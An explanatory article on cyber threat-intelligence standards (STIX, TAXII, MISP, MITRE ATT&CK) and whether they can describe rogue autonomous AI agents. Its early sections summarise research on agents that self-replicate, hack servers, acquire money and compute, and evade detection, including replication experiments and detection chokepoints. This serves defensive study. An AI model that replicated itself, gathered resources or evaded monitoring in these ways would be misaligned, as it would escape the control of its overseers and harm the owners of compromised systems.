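# Threat indicator standards (STIX, TAXII, MITRE ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS) and their extension to autonomous AI agents

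## Threat indicators and the traces of a rogue AI agent

Cyber threat intelligence means collecting and sharing information about attacks on computer systems, so that an intrusion at one organisation can serve as a warning to others. Since the early 2010s, defenders have built common formats and catalogues for this. STIX is a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between organisations. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. These standards were designed with human attackers in mind. AI agents have since broken into systems and escaped environments meant to contain them, and it remains unclear how well the standards could describe an agent that runs with nobody in charge of it.

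### Observables, indicators and TTPs

In a hypothetical but ordinary intrusion, an accountant at a manufacturing firm opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. The file installs a small program that contacts a server abroad every ten minutes for instructions. The intruder copies the accountant's password, logs in to the firm's file server at three in the morning and sends the customer database out of the firm's network.

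The firm's investigators will find several observables, which are facts that can be seen on a computer or network. These include the foreign server's IP address, the name of the account that logged in at night, and the hash of the attachment (a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies it). An observable proves little alone, since the account belongs to the accountant and the address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of honest customers. An observable becomes an indicator once somebody adds context. For example, a computer that contacts this address every ten minutes is probably running this program, and the warning holds from March until about the end of April because intruders change addresses.

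Investigators also try to describe the intruder's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Tactics are the intruder's aims, such as getting in or taking data out. Techniques are the methods for reaching those aims, here a booby-trapped attachment. Procedures are the specific ways this intruder carries out those methods, including the ten-minute interval.

The firm can pass all this to a security company, its industry's sharing centre, or a national response team. Ukraine's team, CERT-UA, issued one such warning in June 2025 about LAMEHUG, malware that queried a language model for its attack commands while it ran. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that these sharing bodies often cover only one industry or one country, which suits an attack on a single sector better than a campaign against many at once.

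Suppose the firm writes up its findings in a four-page document and sends it to two hundred others. An analyst at each one has to find the address in the text, decide whether to block it or only raise an alarm, and type it into the firewall. Another victim may have given the same program a different name. Firewalls also can't extract an expiry date from prose, so the block will stay in place after the hosting company rents the address to somebody else in May, unless someone removes it. STIX removes most of this labour by recording the address, its meaning and its expiry date in fixed fields.

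### The Pyramid of Pain

Some of the indicators the firm shares will be useless within a day. David Bianco, a security researcher, ranked types of indicator by how hard they are for an attacker to change, in a ranking he called the Pyramid of Pain. He published it in a 2013 blog post and added its lowest level in 2014, according to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence vendor.

File hashes form the base. Cisco explains that they are easy to detect and just as easy to replace; changing one byte of the false invoice produces a different hash. IP addresses come next, since the intruder must rent another server to change one, and then domain names, which somebody has to register. The fourth level holds network and host artifacts, the marks a program leaves on a machine or in its traffic, like the ten-minute rhythm. The intruder has to reconfigure or rewrite the program to remove them. Tools are on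 the next level, because a defender who can recognise the program in any form forces the intruder to find or build another. TTPs are at the top, because an intruder who loses them has to learn a new way of working.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that the higher the level at which a defender can detect, the greater the burden on the adversary. Higher-level detection also takes more work for defenders. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, published by Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, notes that hashes and addresses are easy to obtain and load into security tools, while TTPs are harder to identify and apply.

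The pyramid is a rule of thumb about human attackers, and AI makes some indicators easier to change. In 2025, Google's threat researchers described PROMPTFLUX, malware containing an instruction for a language model to rewrite the malware's whole source code every hour. A hash of such a program goes out of date so quickly that there is little time to share it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their tactics as well, which would make the indicators at the top of the pyramid easier to change too. PROMPTFLUX is evidence of this only at the lower levels, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite early research in which agents left recognisable signatures.

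### What makes an agent rogue

An AI model by itself turns input into output. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools in pursuit of a goal. This software is called the scaffold, though some researchers call it a harness or orchestration layer. It gives the model tools and memory, and it repeatedly sends the model the current state of the task, executes the command the model returns, and reports the result back to the model.

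An agent's capabilities depend on its scaffold as well as its model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rebuilt the scaffold around one leading model without changing the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the gain at nearly ten percentage points on a set of hacking tasks. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that an unoptimised one used. A record that names the model but omits the scaffold therefore leaves out a good part of what the agent can do.

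A rogue agent is an AI agent that runs outside the control of any responsible operator. Journalists use the word "rogue" more loosely. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. If a criminal launched that agent and collects the coins, it is under human control and not rogue in the stricter sense. A defender looking at the hijacked models and the mining traffic might be unable to tell whether a person controls the agent.

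*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates the types that had happened by October 2026 (breaking in and breaking out) from those that were still hypothetical (full escape and insider infiltration). Full escape is closest to the strict meaning of "rogue agent". A case where an agent breaks its limits but its operator can still switch it off belongs with the control incidents that governments began to define in 2026.

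### Own weights or a provider's API

Much of what an outsider can see depends on where the model runs. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that receives requests from customers' software.

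An agent that calls a model through an API can run from an ordinary laptop. Each step of its reasoning sends a request to a provider's known internet address under an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer) and adds to that customer's bill. An agent with its own copy of the weights has no provider to bill it or log its requests. According to Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, such an agent leaves almost no traces that an outside observer could see. The owner of the machine it runs on can still see it by checking the machine.

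Bollinger and colleagues interviewed fourteen practitioners about how to detect AI systems outside human control. One, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to AI providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The argument is that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen GPUs (the specialised processors that run them), and often many more, so few companies can serve them and any agent relying on one must go through those companies. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it futile to try to distinguish agents from humans by technical traces. Bollinger and colleagues concede that so much legitimate software now calls AI providers' APIs that traffic volume alone does not indicate a rogue agent.

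The chokepoint also fails when an agent doesn't need a frontier model. A 27-billion-parameter open-weight model running on a single rented GPU has already broken into servers and copied itself onto them.

### What a rogue agent needs in order to keep running

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a "rogue replication threat model" that treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AISI turned a similar idea into a benchmark, RepliBench, in April 2025, with tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, deploying them onto computers, and persisting there. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half the tasks within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families. However, RepliBench scores each skill separately and does not require a model to combine them.

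AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating and persisting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless lists identity checks at cloud companies among the steps that models could not reliably complete. RepliBench uses simplified versions of the real obstacles, as AISI stresses, which helps explain the difference.

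A later experiment bypassed the identity check. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a server, extract login credentials and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, while Opus 4, which is nine months older, succeeded in 2 of 36. Both copied an open-weight model because neither has access to its own weights. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after one initial prompt.

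The targets were easy to compromise. Each had one planted flaw, no intrusion detection and credentials stored where the agent could find them, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the wild is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they did not test. They measured whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether any would do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt in its own evaluations.

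In October 2026, the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. That rating is based on two studies from 2025, including RepliBench, so it does not consider the Air experiment. The review is still correct that no study has shown an agent funding itself, evading detection and spreading for a sustained period against realistic resistance.

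The 2024 and 2025 work listed a rogue agent's needs as money, computing power, access to a model, and persistence, which covers both surviving a shutdown and keeping a memory between sessions. That list still holds up. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would spend about $75 a day on API calls, and Air and colleagues put the rent of a single suitable GPU at $1–2 an hour. Either way, the agent would spend roughly $700 to $2,300 a month, too little to stand out in a cloud company's accounts. An agent that breaks into machines or steals keys may pay nothing.

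| Need | Traces if the agent holds its own weights | Traces if it calls an API | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Wallet transactions, payments for hosting | The same, plus purchases of API credit | Payment firms, hosts and API providers; anyone, on a public blockchain |
| Computing power | Rented or hijacked GPU servers, unusual GPU load | One small machine, hard to tell from any other | Hosting company, owner of the machine |
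| Access to a model | Large weight files, downloads or transfers, a new model-serving process | API keys, accounts, requests to known addresses | Owner of the machine; API provider and network operator |
| Persistence | Further full copies, network scanning, stored prompts and memory | Copies of the scaffold, spare keys and accounts, stored prompts and memory | Owners of the affected machines; API provider for keys and accounts |

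Nearly everything in the table is only an observable, because companies routinely move model weights and start GPU servers. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the agents also copied the files with several different programs, or left the host's copy alone and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They set up each replica differently, so an indicator built on one copy's file paths might not match the next. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the paper cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

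The table also assumes that the agent has left its developer's servers. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An agent still on its developer's servers already has processors, a model and the developer's budget, so it doesn't need a wallet or a stolen key. The evidence of what it does is mostly in the company's internal logs.

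## STIX and TAXII: a common format, 2012 to 2021

Before STIX, defenders mostly shared indicators in emailed lists, spreadsheets and PDF reports. A few formats already existed, but none became the common one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published IODEF in 2007 for incident reports between response teams. Mandiant, a security company, released OpenIOC in 2011 to describe the marks an infection leaves on a computer. That year Christophe Vandeplas of the Belgian military also began MISP, a shared database where organisations enter and compare indicators.

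MITRE presented STIX in 2012, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The first version used XML, a text format that encloses every item in named tags, and it covered nearly everything an analyst might want to record about an attack. In 2015 the department handed STIX and TAXII to OASIS, a consortium that publishes open technical standards, and an OASIS committee has maintained both since. TAXII stood for "Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information" through version 1.1.1, and version 2 replaced "Indicator" with the broader "Intelligence".

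STIX 1 was hard to program for. Its documents nested structures inside one another, and it often allowed several ways to record the same fact, so two programs could follow the standard and still fail to read each other's files. It was also long. OASIS's *STIX Version 1.2.1. Part 6* covers only incidents, and other volumes cover indicators and TTPs. Observables had a separate standard, CybOX. The committee therefore started again with JSON, a plain list of names and values that most web software already reads. It merged CybOX into STIX and tried to leave only one way to record each fact. STIX 2.0 followed in 2017, and version 2.1 became an OASIS Standard in June 2021. STIX 1 files must be converted before a STIX 2 program can read them.

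### The objects and the links between them

OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) represents threat information as a graph of objects joined by links. It defines 19 types of domain object, which hold an analyst's conclusions; 18 types of observable object; and two types of relationship object, which join the others.

| Group | Types | What the types are |
|---|---|---|
| Domain objects | 19 | Attackers and their means: threat actor, intrusion set, campaign, attack pattern, malware, tool, infrastructure. Victims and weaknesses: identity, location, vulnerability. Evidence: indicator, observed data, malware analysis, incident. Response and comment: course of action, report, grouping, note, opinion |
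| Observable objects | 18 | Network: IPv4 address, IPv6 address, MAC address, domain name, URL, autonomous system, network traffic. Computer: file, directory, artifact, process, software, mutex, Windows registry key. Accounts and messages: user account, email address, email message, X.509 certificate |
| Relationship objects | 2 | Relationship, sighting |

The specification's overview lists only 18 domain objects because it omits Incident, which a later chapter defines. OASIS's draft *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) corrects examples and adds a few vocabulary terms but does not change the counts.

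An observable object has no field for an author, a date or a degree of confidence. It can record that the address 198.51.100.3 exists, but not who used it or why. A domain object called Observed Data records when the observable was first and last seen, and how many times. An indicator records the claim that seeing the observable is a sign of malicious activity.

Most links use the Relationship object, which names a source, a target and a type such as "indicates" or "uses". Because the link is a separate object, anyone can add one without changing the records it connects. A security company that has had no contact with the manufacturer in the false invoice example can still link the manufacturer's indicator to its own description of the malware. The Sighting object records that an organisation has seen something already described, and how many times. The two hundred firms that receive a warning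 can use sightings to report whether it matched anything.

Some fields have lists of suggested terms, so that one producer doesn't write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector". Most of these lists are open, so a producer may use its own term, but a receiving program may ignore it.

### A bundle, field by field

The bundle below describes the control server in the accountant's case. The name FalseInvoice and most of the identifiers are invented.

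```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--0b7c1f52-3a9e-4d16-9c84-5e2f7a60d1b3",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "indicator",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "indicator--6f1d2c8e-94b7-4e03-a5d9-1c7e83b2f460",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--c25a7e19-60f3-4b8d-8e47-93d1f0a6b52c",
      "created": "2026-03-04T09:30:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-03-04T09:30:00.000Z",
      "confidence": 80,
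      "object_marking_refs": [
        "marking-definition--34098fce-860f-48ae-8e50-ebd3cc5e41da"
      ],
      "name": "Repeated contact with FalseInvoice server",
      "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
      "pattern": "[network-traffic:dst_ref.value = '198.51.100.3'] REPEATS 5 TIMES WITHIN 3600 SECONDS",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z",
      "valid_until": "2026-05-01T00:00:00Z"
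    },
    {
      "type": "malware",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "malware--a84e3b07-15cd-4f92-b6a1-7d20c9e5f318",
      "created": "2026-03-04T09:30:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-03-04T09:30:00.000Z",
      "name": "FalseInvoice",
      "is_family": true,
      "malware_types": ["remote-access-trojan"]
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "relationship--d3905f6a-b27e-4c41-9f08-62ea1b7c54d9",
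      "created": "2026-03-04T09:31:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-03-04T09:31:00.000Z",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--6f1d2c8e-94b7-4e03-a5d9-1c7e83b2f460",
      "target_ref": "malware--a84e3b07-15cd-4f92-b6a1-7d20c9e5f318"
    }
  ]
}
```

The bundle only groups objects and doesn't relate them, so the third object is needed to link the indicator to the malware with an "indicates" relationship.

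Each STIX object's `id` joins its type to a UUID, a 128-bit number. For domain and relationship objects, the program creating the object normally picks this number at random, so if two firms write indicators for the same server, the indicators get different identifiers. Separate identifiers suit indicators because each indicator is one firm's judgement, and the firms may disagree.

For observables, the program should instead compute the UUID from the object's content. It takes the properties that define the object (for an IP address, the address), writes them in a fixed form and hashes them with a constant that OASIS published. Two people who report 198.51.100.3 independently will both get `ipv4-addr--ff26c055-6336-5bc5-b98d-13d6226742dd`, so a database can merge their reports automatically. Reports of the same file are harder to merge because the calculation also includes the file's name,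 and an intruder can rename an attachment.

The rule is a recommendation, and OASIS didn't always follow it. Another example in the same 2021 document gives 198.51.100.3 a random identifier. The 2025 corrections recalculate the observable identifiers in the examples.

**Authorship and versions.** `created_by_ref` points to an identity object for the manufacturer, which isn't in this bundle, so the recipient has to get it elsewhere. A producer can stay anonymous by leaving the field out. To correct the indicator, the manufacturer reissues it with the same `id` and a later `modified` time, and recipients keep the latest version. The manufacturer can also withdraw the indicator permanently by setting `revoked` to true. Nobody else may do either, so a security company that disagrees must publish a new object under its own identifier, preferably with a "derived-from" link to the original. The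 specification doesn't define what recipients should do with a revoked object, so a firewall that ignores the withdrawal still conforms.

The confidence value runs from 0 to 100 and expresses how sure the producer is that its data are correct, not how dangerous the malware is. OASIS defines how to convert it to several older scales. For example, 80 becomes "High" on the low-medium-high scale. However, no rule defines what evidence is needed for an 80, so two firms may mean different things by it. If the field is absent, the confidence is unspecified, not zero.

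**Sharing markings.** The long identifier in `object_marking_refs` stands for TLP:GREEN in the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. Green allows sharing within the recipient's community but not publicly. A producer can also mark single fields, for instance to restrict a description that names the victim while allowing the address to be shared. Markings are instructions to recipients and do not technically prevent further sharing, and support for them is optional in STIX software.

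**Validity dates.** OASIS requires `valid_from` but leaves `valid_until` optional, although much of the benefit of a machine-readable warning depends on having an end date. In this example, the firewall should drop the rule on 1 May because the indicator expires then. An indicator without an end date stays valid indefinitely.

Even the required fields are easy to forget. A sample indicator in the specification's chapter on bundles omits `pattern_type` and `valid_from`, both of which the chapter on indicators requires.

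### What a pattern can test

The pattern is the part of an indicator that a detection program runs. Its basic unit compares one property of an observable with a fixed value. In the bundle, the property is the destination of some network traffic and the value is the server's address. A pattern can test whether the two are equal, whether a number is larger or smaller, whether a value is in a list, whether text fits a wildcard or regular expression, or whether an IP address falls within a range.

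Square brackets enclose the comparisons that a single observation must satisfy. Outside the brackets, a pattern can combine several observations and limit when they occur. This one would catch the moment of infection in the accountant's case:

```text
([email-message:subject = 'Invoice 2291']
  FOLLOWEDBY [network-traffic:dst_ref.value = '198.51.100.3'])
  WITHIN 3600 SECONDS
```

It matches if a message with that subject arrives and contact with the server follows, both within one hour. `REPEATS` sets a minimum number of matches, and `START` and `STOP` limit matches to a given period.

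The language can't quite express the ten-minute rhythm, though. The pattern in the bundle requires at least five contacts within an hour. A program that calls every ten minutes will satisfy it, but so will one that calls five times in a second and then stops. `WITHIN` sets a maximum time between observations, but no operator sets a minimum. A pattern also can't compare one property with another, compute an average or return any result other than match or no match, such as a score.

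Missing data count as no match. If a firm's sensors don't record email subjects, the second pattern will never match there, and the dashboard will look the same as it would for a clean network.

These limits matter more for TTPs, at the top of Bianco's pyramid, than for the hashes, addresses and domain names at the bottom. STIX represents a technique as an object called an attack pattern, which holds a description for people to read, not a test that software can run. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which is available as STIX data, provides these descriptions.

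A producer who needs more can put a rule from another detection language in the same field and name that language in `pattern_type`. OASIS mentions Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files. The recipient then needs software for that language as well. Support for STIX patterns also varies, because OASIS defines three levels of conformance and the lowest leaves out the operators that join observations, such as `FOLLOWEDBY`.

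### How TAXII moves the data

STIX files can travel by email or on a memory stick. TAXII automates the exchange over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) describes an exchange in which a client, usually a firm's security software, asks a server for data in four steps:

1. **Discovery.** The client sends a request to the address ending in `/taxii2/` and receives a list of the server's API roots.
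2. **API root.** Each API root is a separate area with its own address. A server can give one to a group of banks and another to a group of hospitals and control access to each.
3. **Collections.** Within an API root, the client requests `/collections/` and learns which sets of objects are on offer.
4. **Objects.** The client requests the objects in a collection and adds a condition such as `added_after=2026-03-04T10:00:00.000000Z`. The server returns only what it received after that moment, oldest first.

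If the server has a lot of new material, it sends part of it and indicates that more is available, and the client sends another request. Each reply also includes the time the server received the last object in it. The client stores that time and uses it as the starting point of its next request.

The `added_after` parameter filters STIX objects by when they were added to the collection, not by the dates inside them. If a firm uploads its records from 2023 today, they count as new, and a client that filtered by creation date would miss them.

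The client can narrow a request further, for example to indicators and malware only. It can also submit objects. A large submission may take time to process, so the server provides a status address where the client can check whether the objects were added. OASIS lets each server's operator decide who gets access and how long to keep the data.

In TAXII 2.1, clients receive new objects only when they request them from a server. OASIS planned a second service, called channels, in which a server would push new objects to subscribers as they arrived, but version 2.1 only reserves the names for it. A firm that checks once a day can therefore receive an indicator a day late, even if the victim reported it immediately. That delay may be tolerable for most malware campaigns, but the agent in the experiment by Air and colleagues copied itself across four countries in under three hours.

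### One translator for each organisation

Suppose that 100 organisations each store threat data in their own format and all want to exchange it directly. Every pair needs a translator between its two formats, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 translators. With STIX as a common format, each organisation needs only one translator, between its own format and STIX, for a total of 100. Adding another organisation then requires one new translator instead of 100.

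The calculation overstates the real saving, since many organisations buy the same few security products and already share a format. It also leaves out any information lost in translation to STIX. Two products can both produce valid STIX and still use different optional fields, custom vocabulary terms or patterns that the other can't run. OASIS's *TAXII 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* addresses part of this problem by describing how a client or server can demonstrate that it correctly handles logins, discovery, filtering and other requests. Such tests cover the delivery of the data but not their quality, which researchers have measured on real feeds.

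### Adding what the standard lacks

STIX 2.1 lets anyone extend it to cover threats its designers did not foresee. They do this by publishing an extension definition, an object with a name, a version, an author and a schema that defines the new fields and what they may contain. The schema can be a link to a file that software uses to check the data. An extension can create a new type of object or add fields to an existing one, either in a separate block or alongside the standard fields. It may not change the meaning of anything already in STIX.

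The ten-minute rhythm makes a convenient example. The manufacturer could define an extension with one new field and add this block to the malware object:

```json
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--5e7b90c4-2f16-4ad8-8c33-b1f4620d9e7a": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "contact_interval_seconds": 600
  }
}
```

Any program that supports the extension can now read the interval. Under OASIS's rules, a program that doesn't support it may either ignore the block and process the rest, or reject the content. The mechanism's weakness is that a new field takes only an afternoon to define but is useless until other people's software supports it. Two producers can also define the same idea under different names. If they place new fields directly among the standard ones, they can use the same name for different ideas, and STIX has no rule for settling the conflict.

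The committee tried to bring some order to this in 2025. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), a draft note of 31 March and not a standard, classifies every extension by three things:

- **Where it is kept.** The committee runs a public collection on GitHub, the Common Object Repository. An extension can also be in somebody else's repository or stay private within a group.
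- **Who manages it.** Contributors to the common repository sign a licence agreement, and the committee controls the copy there. They may go on developing their own copy under another name.
- **What the committee thinks of it.** It may advise people to use an extension, adopt it as a candidate for a future version of STIX, do both, or take no position.

A candidate needs a committee vote. Members then write a working draft, and if the committee approves it after review, it is merged into the draft of the next specification. This doesn't guarantee a place in the final text. If the extension is included, its fields become ordinary STIX fields and the block with the long identifier disappears. The committee then has to decide how to handle data in the old form, and the note favours accepting both forms while validators warn about the older one.

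Some extensions will probably never follow this path. The note cites ATT&CK and Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 as examples of outside frameworks that are awkward to fix in a specification because they have their own owners and release dates. Extensions for AI systems, which came later, involve the same choice between speed and inclusion in the standard.

The OASIS validator, which tests whether a file is correct STIX, is designed to accept any extension whose schema it can't find. This keeps private extensions usable, but it also lets a file pass with unchecked fields, so passing is weak evidence that a recipient will understand the file.

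### Incidents: a stub and its extension

The largest gap in STIX 2.1 that an extension has had to fill is in describing incidents. An indicator can describe malware in detail, but an Incident object has only a name and a free-text description beyond the fields that all domain objects share. It has no fields for when the incident began, whom it affected or how badly. OASIS calls the object a stub and suggests that people extend it.

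STIX 1 could describe incidents in more detail than STIX 2. MITRE's XML schema for version 1.0.1 includes fields for times, victims, affected assets and impact, as well as the people who reported the incident and responded to it. A STIX Project guide shows how to record when an incident was discovered separately from when the record was written. STIX 2 dropped these fields, which were meant to be restored later.

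A small group within the committee took on the work. In May 2022, Mates announced in *STIX Incident Core Extension now Live* that the first version was in the common repository, and hoped it would enter the next release of STIX 2. That version kept events, impacts and tasks inside the Incident object, which worked badly for complex cases. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), a draft dated 8 July, makes each a separate object.

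The Incident itself must now include a determination, such as "suspected", "confirmed" or "blocked", and the status of the investigation. It can also include a criticality score from 0 to 100, counts of the people and systems affected, and an estimate of how hard recovery will be. If the counts are missing, a recipient should assume that the victim isn't sharing them. To state that no customers were affected, the victim has to enter a zero.

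An Impact object records one of the seven kinds of harm the suite defines, including lost availability, leaked information, physical damage and financial loss. When the harm gets worse or better, the analyst closes the current Impact and links it to a new one, so the chain shows how the harm developed. A Task object records part of the response. Because a task can go wrong, the draft allows analysts to link it to events it caused as well as events it blocked.

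An Event is a harmful activity, or one that somebody investigates because it might be harmful. This is the most useful part of the suite for AI agents, because under the draft the activity need not come from an attacker. It can be a mistake by a user or administrator, for example. Recording a goal is also optional, as not all events have one. An analyst can therefore record harm without assuming an attacker, which is difficult with the older objects because they are built around threat actors and campaigns. The suite offers three types of object to represent who or what performed the event, namely an identity, malware or a tool.

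The suite is still an extension. The April 2025 corrections did not change the Incident object in STIX 2.1, so a program that follows only the standard will read an incident's name and description and may skip everything else.

### MISP's format

MISP has remained in use alongside STIX. It grew from Vandeplas's database into a free platform that response teams and sharing groups run on their own servers, which exchange data directly in MISP's own JSON format.

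The central record in MISP is an event, which here means a folder for one case, whereas in the incident suite it means a single activity. The folder contains attributes, each of which is one value, such as an IP address, with a type, a category and a switch that sets whether detection systems should use it. The switch serves part of the purpose of a STIX indicator, since an address goes to the firewall only when the switch is on and is otherwise background information. An event is quicker to fill in than a STIX graph but records less about how the values relate. When attributes belong together, such as a file's name, size and hash, users group them in an object that follows a template.

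Templates extend MISP much as extension definitions extend STIX. One template in MISP's repository now copies the STIX 2.1 Incident object and its core extension, with fields for the name, the recoverability and any scores. MISP automatically links cases that contain the same value, which helps when two victims report the same address. The template turns this linking off for recoverability, since it isn't useful to link two cases just because both describe recovery as "regular".

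MISP can also import and export STIX, so a group that uses it still needs only one translator to reach everyone else. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that leads MISP's development, also co-chairs the OASIS committee for STIX and TAXII, and his colleague Christian Studer is an editor of the 2025 corrections.

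## ATT&amp;CK: a vocabulary for adversary behaviour, from 2013

STIX lets an analyst record an attacker's method but doesn't supply an agreed name for it. One analyst might describe the method in the accountant's case as "weaponised invoice" and another as "malicious spam with a dropper". A program comparing the two records would find no match. ATT&CK provides a shared name and number for the method, Phishing (T1566).

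MITRE first built ATT&CK for its own exercises. In 2010 it set up FMX, a research environment on a part of its live corporate network with about 250 machines. One team imitated known intruders there, and another tried to detect that activity in the data the machines recorded. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours to plan the attacks and score the defence. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), dates the first list to September 2013. It covered only Windows networks. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

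*Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) uses an invented intruder to show that a list of addresses, near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, would be of little help. The intruder changes servers every few days, tests malware against antivirus products before using it, and sends stolen documents out over an ordinary encrypted web connection. The report also cites a finding by FireEye, a security company, that organisations took a median of 146 days to discover a compromise in 2015. By then, the intruder would have replaced its first servers dozens of times. The steps it takes inside the network, which include looking up accounts and nearby machines, copying stored passwords, and gathering documents in one place, change less. The report tags the whole intrusion with 28 ATT&CK techniques.

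MITRE's exercises indicated that defenders could detect such behaviour amid normal network use. However, the attacking team took its methods from the same catalogue, so the exercises are weak evidence that defenders could detect methods outside it.

### From tactic to procedure

ATT&CK has separate catalogues for company networks (Enterprise), mobile devices and industrial control systems. The counts below are for version 20 of the Enterprise catalogue and come from MITRE's October *Updates* (2026).

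| Component | What it records | Form in STIX | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate aim | MITRE's own object type | 15 |
| Technique | A method of reaching that aim | Attack pattern | 227 |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of one technique | Attack pattern | 479 |
| Procedure | How a particular attacker or program carried out a technique | "Uses" relationship | No count |
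| Group | A named attacker, or a set of activity that analysts attribute to one | Intrusion set | 178 |
| Software | Malware, or a legitimate tool that attackers use | Malware or tool | 842 |
| Campaign | Related intrusions over a limited period | Campaign | 57 |
| Mitigation | A type of measure that can prevent a technique from working | Course of action | 44 |

An intruder who wants to run code on a victim's computer is pursuing the tactic Execution. One technique for this is Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), which covers the use of programs that run typed or scripted commands. A sub-technique's identifier adds a point and three digits, so PowerShell, a scripting program that comes with Windows, is T1059.001.

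*CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), a collection of threat reports labelled with ATT&CK techniques, describes a procedure from a report on the Ryuk ransomware. A PowerShell script connects to a remote address, then downloads and runs a program that lets the intruder control the machine. A procedure can involve several techniques, and the download also fits Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105).

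ATT&CK includes a detection strategy titled "Abuse of PowerShell for Arbitrary Execution". A defender might apply it by looking for a PowerShell process that contacts an unfamiliar address and then starts a new program. This rule would still work if an intruder moved to another server, but it could also flag an administrator installing software.

MITRE gives a behaviour its own entry if attackers carry it out in a distinct way, or if defenders detect and prevent it in a distinct way. Process injection, which hides code inside a running program, has its own entry. SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a badly built web form, is only an example under Exploit Public-Facing Application, because its many variants call for much the same defence.

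One action can also belong to different tactics. An intruder may delete files to avoid detection or to harm the victim, and the second falls under Impact, a tactic MITRE added in 2019. The log shows the same deletion either way, so the analyst has to infer the aim. An AI agent that deletes files while tidying up after a task may have neither aim.

### Observed use, and the delay it causes

MITRE draws most entries from public reports of real intrusions. Any claim that a group used a technique must cite a public source, and MITRE doesn't accept leaked or classified material. This requirement keeps the catalogue from filling up with attacks that are possible in theory but too difficult or useless for anyone to try.

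As an exception to the rule, MITRE also considers incidents it learns about privately. It also sometimes includes methods that security researchers have published but that no intruder is yet known to have used, because intruders often copy such work.

The drawback is that the catalogue lags behind events. Somebody has to discover an intrusion and publish an account, and MITRE has to turn that account into an entry for one of its two main releases a year. A technique first reported in early May 2026 would have just missed version 19. Unless MITRE put it in August's minor release, it would have waited until version 20 on 13 October. Many techniques probably wait much longer because, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, victims never disclose the vast majority of discovered incidents. Public reports also cover Windows better than Linux or macOS.

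ATT&CK's design paper says that a catalogue built mostly on theory or simulated attacks may borrow ATT&CK's method but isn't ATT&CK. A rogue agent's break-ins would largely match existing techniques, but ATT&CK would normally add behaviour peculiar to such agents only after a reported case. Nobody has yet reported such an attacker, so there is no set date for adding it. Version 20 did add AI-related techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

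### Citing a technique in a feed

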